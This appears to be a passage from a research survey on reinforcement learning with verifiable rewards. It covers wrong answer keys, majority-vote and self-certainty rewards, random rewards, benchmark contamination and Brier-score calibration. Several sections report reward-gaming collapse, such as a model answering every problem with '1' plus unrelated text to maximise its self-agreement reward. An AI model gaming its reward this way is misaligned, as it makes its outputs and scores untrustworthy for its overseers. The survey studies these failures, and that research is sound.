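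Zhu and Kang (2026) reached a much less optimistic conclusion in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. An earlier team had made a dataset of supposedly wrong answer keys from the mistakes of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and reported that training this model entirely on wrong keys came within 5% of training on correct ones. Zhu and Kang re-examined the dataset and found that at least 16% of the keys had been mislabeled as wrong because the original checks missed alternative solutions or equivalent formats.

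After removing those, they trained the same model on the remaining 12,769 problems. It scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than after training on correct keys, and 10.0 points lower on AIME problems. Rewarding any answer in the right format gave similar results. Five algorithms that might have reduced the damage did no better than ordinary GRPO when half the keys were wrong.

Zhu and Kang also tested errors that people had made. They found and corrected 372 faulty entries in a sample of 600 questions that each require a database query. Models trained on the uncorrected sample were 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate than those trained on the corrected one.

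The disagreement is partly about the kind of error. Lv and colleagues reversed rewards at random, whereas a wrong answer key consistently rewards one mistake. In the mathematics experiment, the model was already inclined to make that mistake. Zhu and Kang argue that random reversals poorly represent the errors verifiers make in practice, because most verifiers apply fixed rules.

The two studies' conclusions differ more than their measured losses. Lv and colleagues' model scored 3.8 points lower on MATH-500 when 40% of rewards were reversed, and Zhu and Kang's scored a little over 3 points lower when 50% of keys were wrong. Lv and colleagues' result looks impressive partly because their model started at 4.8%. Some of its improvement may have come from learning the expected answer format, since Zhu and Kang found that rewarding format alone raised accuracy.

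Other differences in training matter too. Gupta and Joshi report that Plesner and colleagues (2026) reversed every reward in up to 15% of groups, and performance stayed within 2 points of training without errors. Reversing the rewards for only 10% of individual answers lowered performance by 3.0 to 4.7 points. El Mansouri and colleagues (2026) found that random errors lowered performance by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. They trained for a fixed time, penalised movement away from the original model and left out clipping. Restoring clipping recovered about 6 points in a short test.

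Training with entirely wrong answer keys also shows a limit of the theory. A verifier with a wrong key rejects every right answer and accepts the matching wrong one, so J is negative for any question on which the model ever gives that wrong answer. But accuracy on new problems did not collapse, and single-attempt accuracy stayed above the untrained model's. The equation describes one question at a time, and mistakes that differ from question to question need not become a general habit.

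All of this evidence comes from a narrow set of models. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, and few used models with more than 32 billion parameters.

### Who measured confidence?

None of these three training studies measured confidence directly. Rad and colleagues reported accuracy on the first attempt, so the near-certainty of their policies is a prediction of the equation rather than a measurement. Egashira and colleagues tracked the true reward, the false-positive rate, and how often a model solved a question at least once in several attempts. With the "Certainly" trigger, Qwen was right on 64% of single attempts but solved 90% of questions within 16 attempts. Its answers evidently still varied a lot, so accuracy can plateau without the model becoming certain.

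Zhu and Kang came closest to measuring confidence, by recording policy entropy. When the answer keys were entirely wrong, entropy averaged 9% lower than with correct keys, and training reward averaged 149% higher. They interpret this as a "confirmation bias loop", in which the model earns easy rewards for mistakes it already tends to make and stops exploring. Lower entropy with lower accuracy is consistent with growing overconfidence, but the difference in entropy is small, and they did not compare the model's confidence in right and wrong answers.

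Gupta and Joshi recommend that future studies report the verifier's error rates on the model's own answers at the start and end of training, and track the true reward alongside the training reward. They advise against using entropy as a sign of healthy training. Their recommendations do not include measuring calibration.

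## What happens when an agent's own agreement or certainty is its reward?

The verifiers discussed so far compare an answer with something outside the model, such as an answer key or a set of tests. Many problems have no answer key, so researchers have tried rewarding language models for signs that usually accompany right answers, such as giving the same answer repeatedly. These rewards measure the model's own confidence, so training on them raises confidence directly but raises accuracy only as long as confident answers tend to be right.

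### How a model's outputs become a reward

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) divides these rewards into those based on agreement between answers and those based on certainty within a single answer.

The usual agreement reward is based on a majority vote. The model answers a question several times, and each answer gets a reward of 1 if it matches the most common answer and 0 otherwise. The average reward on a question is therefore the share of answers that match the most common one, which is also often used as a measure of confidence.

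Certainty rewards use the probabilities the model assigns to tokens. Self-certainty is the average KL divergence between a uniform distribution over all possible next tokens and the model's distribution. For a choice between two tokens, it is 0 if each has a probability of 50% and 1.61 if the probabilities are 99% and 1%. Another version rewards low entropy. Neither reward depends on whether the more likely token is correct.

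He et al. conclude that all these rewards sharpen the model's initial distribution, making answers that were already likely even more likely. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (2026) similarly notes that they reinforce what the model already prefers.

### A majority vote on 16 answers

Suppose a model answers a question 16 times. Nine answers give the same wrong result, five are right, and two give other wrong results. Under majority voting, the nine matching answers get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0, so the mean reward is 9/16 = 0.5625 and the standard deviation is 0.496. The table compares the resulting GRPO advantages with those from rewarding answers that match the true answer.

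| Answers | Number | Advantage with majority vote | Advantage with true answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong majority result | 9 | +0.88 | −0.67 |
| Right result | 5 | −1.13 | +1.48 |
| Other wrong results | 2 | −1.13 | −0.67 |

Majority voting accepts none of the right answers to this question and nine of the eleven wrong ones, so its Youden's index J is −0.82. If those nine answers had been right, J would have been 1. Majority voting therefore verifies answers perfectly on some questions and rewards only errors on others.

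The update also makes the next vote more likely to have the same result. If only two answers are possible and the wrong one has a probability of 60%, it wins a vote of 15 about 79% of the time, rising to 95% once its probability reaches 70%. *Co-RL* (2026) proves that, on average, such training moves the probability of a right answer further from 50%, whether it starts above or below. Here the model produces the evidence itself, whereas the self-confirming bandit learner chose which arm's rewards it would see.

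Taking more samples does not solve this problem. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that the winning answer varies less with larger groups of samples, but if the model's most probable answer is wrong, the vote selects a wrong answer more often.

A model can still improve a lot by training on its own majority votes. Suppose it gives the right answer 40% of the time and each of six wrong answers 10% of the time. The most common answer across many attempts will nearly always be right, even though most single attempts are wrong. Training the model to give that answer can raise its accuracy from 40% to nearly 100%.

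### From matching true labels to always answering "1"

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) tested majority voting in long training runs. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, with RLOO, basing the reward on the model's own majority votes in one run and on the true answers in another. At each step, the model answered 16 problems 32 times each. They made this comparison on three sets of problems: 12,000 from MATH, 919 from earlier AIME competitions, and 17,398 from the harder DAPO dataset. They then tested the trained models on the 2024 and 2025 AIME and on the AMC, another American competition.

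Early in training, accuracy rose about as fast with votes as with true answers. At its peak, accuracy with votes was roughly double the original model's on all three training sets, and on MATH and the AIME problems it essentially matched the best results from true answers.

With the DAPO problems, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps, at about 75% of the final accuracy of the model trained on true answers. It then collapsed, while the model trained on true answers kept improving. As accuracy collapsed, the self-generated reward suddenly jumped, and so did the KL divergence from the original model, which measures how far the token probabilities had moved.

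After 1,200 steps, the model answered every problem with a boxed 1 and some unrelated text. When asked how many positive perfect squares below 2023 are divisible by 5, it wrote "espionage" and then 1, but the right answer is 8. The extra text was nearly random, so token entropy was very high even though the final answers were identical. Someone who measured confidence by low entropy would have missed this failure.

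A model that gives the same answer to every question always agrees with itself, so it earns the maximum reward. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about a model that always answers 0. Shafayat and colleagues also saw a collapse when they trained a larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on DAPO, and when they trained the first model on MATH for more than two passes through the data.

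### Why different questions end up with the same answer

A model can end up giving the same answer to thousands of questions. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, attributes this to parameters that affect its answer to every question, such as a general preference for a particular number. A wrong vote can make the model certain of a wrong answer to one question, but it does not explain why so many questions get the same answer.

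In Ding's simplified model, each question has one parameter of its own and shares another with all the rest. With N questions, each question's own parameter receives 1/N of the training signal, so the model becomes certain of separate answers more slowly when the training set is larger. The shared parameter receives signal from every question, so a shared bias grows at a rate that does not depend on N. If the separate answers become certain first, the bias fades. Otherwise, it can grow until every question gets the same answer.

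For questions with two possible answers and votes of three, the bias grows only while the preferred answers have probabilities below about 79%. Collapse requires more than roughly this many questions:

N_c = ln(1/δ) / (λ² × ln(F*/F))

Here δ is the initial size of the shared bias, which comes from sampling noise, and λ is the strength of the shared parameter's effect. F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1) is the average push that a question's own votes give its preferred answer, where p is the probability of that answer. F* is the maximum of F, about 0.096. Raising p from 62% to 73% makes the critical number of questions about nine times as large, so a model that starts out less certain collapses with far fewer questions.

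This fits He and colleagues' finding that training was stable with up to 128 problems but consistently went wrong with 512 or more. In Ding's experiments with a small neural network, removing the shared direction prevented collapse and restoring it caused collapse. But the theory's predictions of which networks would collapse were right no more often than a prediction that all of them would.

The size of the training set may also explain why Shafayat and colleagues saw no collapse when they trained on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME. The model soon gave the same answer to a given problem nearly every time, so the votes no longer provided a signal to learn from.

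### Which models and subjects collapse

He and colleagues found that accuracy rose and then fell with every self-generated reward they tested. The timing depended more on the starting model than on the details of training.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen and Llama models on mathematics, science and graph puzzles, using 1,024 training problems. Rewarding answers by majority vote produced lasting improvement only for Qwen2.5-Math, on mathematics and science. Qwen2.5-3B improved on science at first but collapsed after 500 steps, as its answers converged on a single output. Rewarding self-certainty led to collapse in every setting.

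Researchers can follow this kind of confidence during training with the majority ratio, which is the share of answers that match the winning answer. In *From the Inside Out*, Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026) tracked it while training Qwen2.5-7B on the 2024 AIME. The ratio rose much faster when rewards came from voting than when they came from true answers. Accuracy levelled off around step 125, soon after the ratio reached its ceiling. Final accuracy was 22% with voting and 63% with true answers.

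Their results for five models, averaged over the 2024 AIME, AMC and MATH-500, show how much the benefit of voting varies:

| Model | Before training | Majority vote | True answers | Share of the gain achieved by voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33.2% | 51.6% | 78.7% | 40% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 30.0% | 54.5% | 61.2% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 22.2% | 43.6% | 46.4% | 88% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.7% | 32.2% | 44.8% | 38% |
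| Qwen3-8B | 22.3% | 62.1% | 63.2% | 97% |

These models trained on the test questions themselves, so the ones that received true answers could have memorised some of those answers. Qwen3-8B started at only 1.5% on the 2024 AIME, whereas Ma and colleagues measured 27.5% before their training, so some of its large gain may have come from learning to give answers in the expected form.

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* reports the most extreme case. When Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct trained on the 2025 AIME, almost none of its majority answers were right, and its majority ratio approached 1 while its accuracy fell to zero. He et al. report that training on small datasets avoided collapse even when all of the model's initial preferences were wrong, but a small dataset did not prevent collapse here.

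### Why wrong votes can still teach the right thing

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) explain in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* why voting often works despite many wrong majorities. They argue that the effect on a single question matters little because each training step combines the gradients (the directions in which the parameters should change) from many questions. With batches of 64 to 128 questions, a question's own gradient caused less than 1% of the change in the model's output for that question.

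In the first training batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions. The combined update from voting still raised the expected true reward on 82% of those questions, because the effect of the other questions outweighed that of the wrong votes.

Wilson and colleagues split the voting update into two parts:

voting update = (1 − β) × true-label update + misdirection

The number β measures shrinkage, the part of the true-label update that voting fails to deliver. Shrinkage acts much like a smaller learning rate. Misdirection is the part at right angles to the true-label update, so it changes what the model learns. If R is the size of the misdirection divided by the size of the true-label update, then

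R² = ε × (s_e²/s_g²) × [1 + (εB − 1)ρ_e] / [1 + (B − 1)ρ_g]

B is the number of questions in the batch, and ε is the share with a wrong majority. For one question, s_e is the typical size of the error and s_g is the typical size of the true-label gradient. Error coherence, ρ_e, is the average alignment between the errors on different questions, and ρ_g is the same for the true-label gradients. Coherence is 0 if the directions are unrelated and 1 if they are identical.

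A high error rate is much less harmful if the errors differ from question to question. Suppose 30% of majority answers are wrong, s_e equals s_g, and ρ_g is 0.02. If the errors are unrelated, most of them cancel, and R falls from 0.22 with 256 questions to 0.08 with 2,560. If the errors are as coherent as the true signal, the same increase in questions lowers R only from 0.35 to 0.31, and no batch size can bring it below 0.30.

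For Qwen3-4B-Base, the true-label gradients had a coherence of 0.022 on questions where the majority answer was right and 0.007 where it was wrong. The coherence of the voting errors was below 0.001, about the same as for a random reward. Wilson and colleagues then estimated the cosine between the average voting update and the average true-label update, where 1 means the same direction and −1 means the opposite. After they corrected for sampling noise, the cosine was 1 within the margin of error on all five models they tested.

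They also corrupted the true labels of Qwen3-1.7B-Base's answers, either at random or by a rule that rejected the longest right answers and accepted the shortest wrong ones. The table shows the corrected cosine between the update from each set of corrupted labels and the true-label update.

| Share of labels flipped | At random | By answer length |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
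| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Sampling error can push these estimates above 1. Random flips multiply the average update by 1 − 2ε, where ε is now the share of labels flipped. When 30% are flipped, the update keeps its direction but shrinks to 40% of its size. When the same share is flipped according to length, the update points slightly away from the right direction. This agrees with the evidence that systematic verifier errors do more harm than random ones.

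Self-certainty also makes coherent errors because it favours the same kind of answer on every question. Its cosine was 0.90 on this model and 0.54 on Qwen2.5-7B. Controlling for answer length raised both to about 0.96, so length accounted for much of the difference between the models.

The main comparison leaves out questions where all 16 answers earned the same true reward. If all 16 are wrong, true labels produce no update, but a vote can still reward a wrong answer. Including the omitted questions for Qwen3-4B-Base raised R from 0.43 to 0.75. The corrected cosine stayed close to 1, but the actual update from a batch of this size was much less accurate.

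### Can both findings be right?

Wilson and colleagues' results cover only early training. They trained one model, Qwen3-4B-Base, for 26 steps of 256 questions each, or about 6,700 questions. The model in Shafayat and colleagues' DAPO run had trained on 6,400 to 9,600 questions when its accuracy peaked, and 19,200 by step 1,200. By this measure, Wilson and colleagues stopped at about the point where a collapse might begin, although the models and batch sizes differed.

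Voting clearly helped during the 26 steps. Among the hardest MATH-500 problems, which the model did not train on, the majority answer was initially wrong on 66 and right on 68. After 20 steps, it had become right on 13 of the 66 and wrong on three of the 68. Across all of MATH-500, the accuracy of the majority answer rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with voting and to 84.5% with true labels.

The model also showed early signs of overconfidence. The gap between the voting reward and accuracy grew from 9 to 15 percentage points when the model trained on votes, but stayed at 9 to 10 points when it trained on true labels. Entropy rose sharply after step 15 of the voting run, a change that Wilson and colleagues did not analyse.

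They also checked whether errors from different steps cancel. Over nine steps, the total error grew roughly as the number of steps to the power 0.59, slightly faster than the 0.54 expected if the errors had no common direction. The total true-label update grew faster, with a power of 0.76. So a small shared error was accumulating, but it was not yet overtaking the useful signal.

Ding's theory suggests how voting could agree with true labels early in training and training could still collapse later. At first, the wrong majorities differ from question to question, so most of their effects cancel. If one answer, such as 1, starts to win votes on many questions, the errors point in the same direction, and larger batches can't remove them. This explanation has not been confirmed in a large language model, because Wilson and colleagues did not follow training into a collapse and Shafayat and colleagues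 did not measure how closely the errors aligned.

The two groups also used very different batch sizes. In the example with unrelated errors, R is 0.48 for a batch of 16 questions, the size Shafayat and colleagues used, and 0.22 for a batch of 256. Smaller batches leave more misdirection in each step, although some of it can cancel over several steps.

### Safeguards

The simplest safeguard is to stop training before accuracy falls. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of the DAPO problems, about 170, with their true answers. Stopping when accuracy on these problems peaked gave close to the best accuracy on the other tests. This method needs few labels, but it misses any improvement that longer training on true answers would have brought.

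Another option is to collect votes once, from the original model, and keep them as fixed labels. A template answer that appears later in training then can't change the labels. In Shafayat and colleagues' experiment, training this way was much more stable than using new votes at every step, and about as effective. But the labels don't improve with the model. Wilson and colleagues found that after 20 steps, old labels produced 63% of the update that true labels would have produced, compared with 98% for new votes.

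Training on easier questions also helps. Shafayat and colleagues trained on the easiest third of the DAPO problems, ranked by either the original model's accuracy or its majority ratio. Neither version collapsed in three passes through the data, and accuracy was comparable to that from training on all the problems with true answers. The self-generated reward soon levelled off at about 0.9, which left little to learn from. The researchers note that longer training could still cause a collapse.

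Some methods reward variety to counteract the pressure to agree. Yang and colleagues reduce the weight of a question when the number of different answers is at most a tenth of the number of samples. This slowed the rise in the majority ratio but raised average accuracy by only 0.1 to 1.0 percentage points. Ding tested a bonus for varied answers across a whole batch. In the small network, it stopped one answer from taking over, but the collapse then took another form and accuracy still suffered.

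Zhang and colleagues reward an answer if the intermediate reasoning steps already point towards it, and add a bonus for exploring less likely steps. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model reached 51.2% on MATH problems with this method, compared with 51.8% for GRPO with true answers. The reward still comes from the model's own probabilities, so it could favour reasoning that is consistently wrong.

Other methods use additional models. *Co-RL* uses one model's votes to supervise another, while *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* uses an ensemble to estimate rewards and selects training examples by how much the models disagree. Using several models helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes.

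Training before reinforcement learning can matter as much as the reward. After Rahman and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on 43,500 mathematics problems with fully written-out reasoning, the model could learn from majority votes. Training on the same problems with only the final solutions did not have this effect. Further pretraining on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text increased the benefit of the written-out reasoning.

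None of these measures gives the reward an independent source of truth. In their survey of such methods, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) warn that feedback becomes more vulnerable to miscalibration and correlated errors as it depends less on independent evidence. A study by He and colleagues therefore recommends tasks where checking an answer is easier than finding it, such as factorising a number, where multiplying the factors confirms the result. In their preliminary experiments, rewards based on this difference in difficulty produced sustained improvement without the collapse they had seen with agreement and certainty rewards.

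## Do gains from random rewards show that a model has learned?

Rewarding a language model by coin flip has sometimes raised its test scores nearly as much as rewarding right answers. Unlike rewards for agreement or certainty, random rewards don't depend on what the model answers, so they can't teach it which answers are right. The gain must come from something else. Random rewards can also make a model more confident, so its confidence and accuracy may both rise as if it had learned which answers are right.

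### The experiment

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems for 300 steps with five rewards. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training.

| Reward | What earns it | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| True answer | The right answer | +29.1 |
| Majority vote | The original model's most common answer | +27.1 |
| Wrong answer | A wrong answer that the original model often gave | +24.1 |
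| Random | A coin flip | +21.4 |
| Format | Any answer in the required box | +13.8 |

Random rewards still added 15 to 20 points when each answer had only a one-in-a-thousand chance of a reward, although about 98% of groups of 16 answers contained no reward and had no effect. Models from two other families, Llama and OLMo2, gained little from random or wrong-answer rewards, or got worse.

Random rewards carry no information about which answers are right, even when most of the rewarded answers are right. If 12 of 16 answers are right, a coin flip rewards about six of those 12, and GRPO then makes the rewarded ones more likely and the rest less likely. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Probe with Participation Trophies* that replacing the answer key with any other would leave the range of possible training runs unchanged. In terms of verifier errors, J is 0 because a coin flip is as likely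 to reward a wrong answer as a right one, so the theory predicts only drift in no particular direction.

### A useful habit

Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its MATH-500 answers, although it couldn't run the code and had to guess the output. These answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6%. If both success rates had stayed the same, this shift alone would have raised accuracy to about 59.5%, accounting for roughly half of the gain.

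Other models did not have this habit, or were less accurate when they used it. OLMo2-7B-SFT wrote code in 98% of its answers, but was right 21% of the time with code and 40% without. Making Qwen2.5-Math-7B begin every answer with a sentence saying it would use Python raised its accuracy by 15 points without further training. The same sentence lowered the accuracy of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct by 21.6 points.

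Shao and colleagues also rewarded any answer containing "python", and Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved. In Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiments, models lost nearly all their accuracy when the verifier accepted any answer with that word. The difference is explained by conditional advantage, which is how much more accurate answers with the word are than the model's answers overall, in standard deviations. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 it is about (0.609 − 0.494)/0.5 = +0.23, so as the word becomes more common, so do better answers.

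Python use explains only part of the gains. When Shao and colleagues withheld rewards from answers with code, the format reward stopped helping, but the wrong-answer reward still raised the MATH-500 score as much as before. When rewards were based on true answers, the model used more Python at first and then less as it became better at reasoning in words. This suggests that the model learned more from true rewards than a preference for code.

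### Did clipping favour the habit?

Random rewards might strengthen whatever a model already does often, even though they should be as likely to weaken a habit as to strengthen it. Shao and colleagues suggest that clipping causes this bias. Once a token's probability has risen by a fifth, GRPO ignores further rewards for it but still applies penalties. This limit restricts rare tokens more than common ones, and it never affects a token already at 85%, because its probability can't rise by another fifth.

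When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, accuracy did not rise on average. The average token probability, which had risen with clipping, stayed about the same. But two of their three ways of removing clipping also cut the number of updates to an eighth. With the third, results varied so much that some runs still reached high accuracy. In 2025, Shao and colleagues left the exact mechanism open, while the 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* presents clipping as the explanation.

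Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same model and similar settings, and got nearly the opposite result. Accuracy often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it, which suggests that the gains do not depend on clipping. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculate that the ordinary update was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This difference in size is weaker evidence, because random rewards make the ordinary updates cancel on average, while a small bias from clipping can accumulate.

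Other experiments also found gains without clipping. Mao and colleagues saw them in an early set of 55 runs in which no token reached the clipping limits. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) reports significant gains with clipping switched off, though its rewards were not random.

### How a coin flip can raise confidence

Suppose a model gives each of two answers with 50% probability, and a random reward moves the score of the first answer up or down by 0.4. The probability of that answer becomes 60% or 40%. Entropy falls from 0.693 to 0.673 in both cases, so the model becomes more confident, but the random reward determines which answer becomes more likely.

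The covariance formula for entropy predicts no change, because random advantages are unrelated to the probabilities of the answers and so the covariance is zero on average. The fall in entropy comes from the higher-order terms that the formula leaves out.

If the model already gives one answer 90% of the time, the same step moves that probability to about 93% or 86%. Entropy rises slightly on average, from 0.325 to 0.330. Chen and colleagues calculate that, with two answers and no clipping, random rewards lower entropy on average when the more likely answer's probability is below 82.4% and raise it when that probability is higher.

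Clipping lowers entropy because it blocks some increases in the probability of rare tokens. If a random step raises or lowers the score of a token with 2% probability by 0.2, its probability becomes 2.43% or 1.64%. The usual 20% limits are at 2.4% and 1.6%, so clipping restricts the increase but not the decrease. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* finds the same pattern more generally, with the upper limit lowering entropy and the lower limit raising it.

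When Chen and colleagues trained models with random rewards, entropy fell steadily with clipping and rose without it. Accuracy improved in some runs of both kinds, so the gain did not require rising confidence. Rising confidence also did not guarantee a gain. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on harder problems from past AIME competitions, accuracy fluctuated but improved little. They warn that on difficult data a model may put most of its probability on wrong answers, and that lowering entropy can then entrench those answers.

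Experiments by Shao and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues show that chance can make a model more confident. Neither group reports calibration, so the experiments don't show how far the model's confidence moves from its accuracy.

### Had the model already seen the test?

Language models learn largely from web text, where benchmark problems often appear with their solutions. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested for this leakage, called contamination. They showed models the first 60% of each problem and asked them to continue. The table gives the share of problems for which each model reproduced the rest word for word.

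| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B correctly answered 53.6% of the incomplete problems from MATH-500, but only 2% of those from LiveMathBench, which was released after the model.

Shao and colleagues found that random rewards added 10.2 points on AIME 2024, while rewards based on true answers added 15.3. On AIME 2025, which is newer than the model, the gains from all rewards not based on true answers ranged from −0.4 to 4.5 points.

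Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems by combining random numbers and operations into long expressions. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on these, correct rewards improved accuracy steadily. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain, and rewarding only wrong answers quickly damaged the model's accuracy. Wu and colleagues conclude that random rewards had helped the model retrieve answers it had memorised.

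This is good evidence that the gain does not carry over to every new problem, but weaker evidence that it came from memorised answers. A long calculation leaves little choice of method, so a habit that helps with MATH-500 may not help there. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for memorised answers inside the network, but it partly assumes its conclusion by treating any question that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards as leaked.

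Chen and colleagues argue that contamination can't explain the gains because random rewards also helped a model from another family. Without clipping, the accuracy of R1-Distill-Llama-8B on MATH-500 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% in 100 steps, before training broke down around step 150. But they note that both the model it was built from and the model that taught it show contamination on MATH-500, so this result can't rule out memorization. Their stronger evidence is that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained much less despite possible contamination, so having seen the test does not seem to be enough to produce large gains.

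They propose instead that stronger models lose less when rewards are random. If c of G answers are right, the average loss is c(G − c)/G. With 16 answers, the loss is 4 when 8 are right and 1.75 when 14 are right. But this loss equals the entire signal that true rewards would have given the right answers, so random rewards give those answers no signal on average. The formula can help explain why strong models fluctuate less during training, but not why they improve.

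### How much of the gain comes from a low starting score?

A model's score before training depends on the prompt. According to *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up by Shao and colleagues, a meaningless prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 19.4 points over the default prompt. If the default score was again 49.4%, the untrained model scored 68.8% with this prompt, only two points below its score after training with random rewards.

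Wu and colleagues found that the official chat template, the standard text placed around each question, sharply lowered the Qwen base models' scores. After training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored about as well as it had without the template before training. They therefore attribute much of the apparent gain to adapting to the template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu criticise papers including *Spurious Rewards* for comparing trained models with understated baselines.

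Chen and colleagues report that Oertell and colleagues (2025) also attribute the gains to evaluation artefacts and to details of the algorithm. In Oertell and colleagues' experiments, random rewards did not consistently improve reasoning and sometimes made it worse.

A low baseline does not fully explain Qwen2.5-Math-7B's gain from random rewards. Other models were tested with the same prompts before and after training and did not show a similar gain, so training must have changed how Qwen2.5-Math-7B responded to its prompt. But a model can adapt to a prompt without getting better at mathematics.

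### Gains on newly written problems

Mao and colleagues have since found gains on problems that the model could not have memorised. They generated arithmetic word problems and trained several versions of OLMo-2-7B, each saved at a different point in its development. At the end of its main pretraining, the model solved 2.5% of the test problems. Training with true rewards added 79.5 percentage points on average, and training with random rewards added 4.3.

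The model then went through a second phase of training on more selective data, which included school arithmetic. A version from early in this phase solved 13.5% of the problems, and training with random rewards added 26.8 points on average. Four of the eight runs accounted for this gain, ending between 59.0% and 77.5%. The effect varied widely across 12 versions from this phase, with average changes from −11.8 to +26.8 points, and only three versions gained more than 10.

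The average gain across runs can be positive even if the rewards don't favour correct answers, because a run that starts at 13.5% accuracy can lose at most 13.5 points but gain up to 86.5. Mao and colleagues often highlight the best run, which exaggerates the effect through maximisation bias. Picking that run also requires the test answers, which provide information about correctness that the training did not use.

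The starting model matters even when the training data are identical. Mao and colleagues took two versions of the model, one from the end of pretraining and one from early in the second phase, and trained both on the same answers with the same coin flips. When the later version wrote the answers, the earlier version gained 2.9 points on average and the later one gained 13.7. The number of right answers in the data can't explain this difference.

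The gains also depend on the prompt. When Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, every score they recorded was between 14.5% and 23%. They interpret such gains as a sign that the model has abilities it doesn't fully use, but acknowledge that it may only have learned to produce its answers more reliably.

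### What remains in dispute

The researchers broadly agree that random rewards don't teach a model which answers are right, and that their effect depends on what the model learned before. They disagree about how much of the gain on MATH-500 comes from memorised answers, better habits or adaptation to the prompt. All three could contribute, and none of the experiments completely separates their effects. The role of clipping is also unsettled, although it is not essential, since scores also rose without it.

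The episode showed that a higher score after reward training is weak evidence of learning without further controls. Researchers need to compare the trained model's score with the best score the untrained model can reach under different prompts, and to test the trained model on problems written after its training data. They should also try more than one model family and report the average of several runs as well as the best.

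A run with random rewards can serve as a control. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 27.1 points with majority-vote rewards and 21.4 with random rewards, so only the remaining 5.7 points are evidence that the votes helped. Many of the successes with self-generated rewards come from Qwen2.5 models on MATH-500, AMC and AIME 2024, where random rewards also produce large gains and there are strong signs of contamination.

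## Which measurements tell learning from confident error?

A test score can rise because of a prompt or a habit rather than learning, and scores that take confidence into account can also mislead. An agent that is always wrong and always gives 0% as its chance of being right gets a perfect score of 0 on both ECE and the Brier score. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, came close to producing such an agent when they trained Qwen2.5-3B with the Brier score as its only reward. Its accuracy ended near zero on all four datasets. Telling learning from confident error therefore takes several measurements, each of which can fail in a different way.

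### What the Brier score is made of

Suppose we group an agent's forecasts by the probability it stated. If the agent said p and the event happened with frequency q, the mean squared error in that group is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

Averaging over the groups, with b for the overall frequency of the event (the base rate), gives a split that Murphy published in 1973:

Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

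- reliability = average of (p − q)²
- resolution = average of (q − b)²
- uncertainty = b(1 − b)

Reliability measures miscalibration, so lower is better despite the name. Resolution is higher when the agent's forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones. Uncertainty is the Brier score of a forecaster who always states the base rate. Siegert (2013), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, points out that forecasts beat that score only if their resolution exceeds their reliability term.

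The table compares two agents that forecast events with a base rate of 50%.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | Always 50% | 90% or 10%, equally often |
| How often the events happen | 50% | 80% and 20% |
| ECE | 0 | 0.10 |
| Reliability | 0 | 0.01 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0.09 |
| Uncertainty | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Brier score | 0.25 | 0.17 |

Agent B is worse calibrated than agent A but has learned more. Its miscalibration is easy to correct, since replacing its 90% forecasts with 80% and its 10% forecasts with 20% would lower its Brier score to 0.16. Agent A can't be improved this way because it gives every event the same forecast. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) proves that resolution equals the variance of the forecasts after this kind of correction.

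However, resolution does not offset every kind of overconfidence. In an example from Siegert, six equally common kinds of event have chances of 5%, 15%, 25%, 35%, 45% and 55%. A forecaster gives the correct chance for the first five but says 100% for the last. The reliability term is 0.034 and the resolution is 0.029, so the forecaster scores slightly worse than someone who always says 30%.

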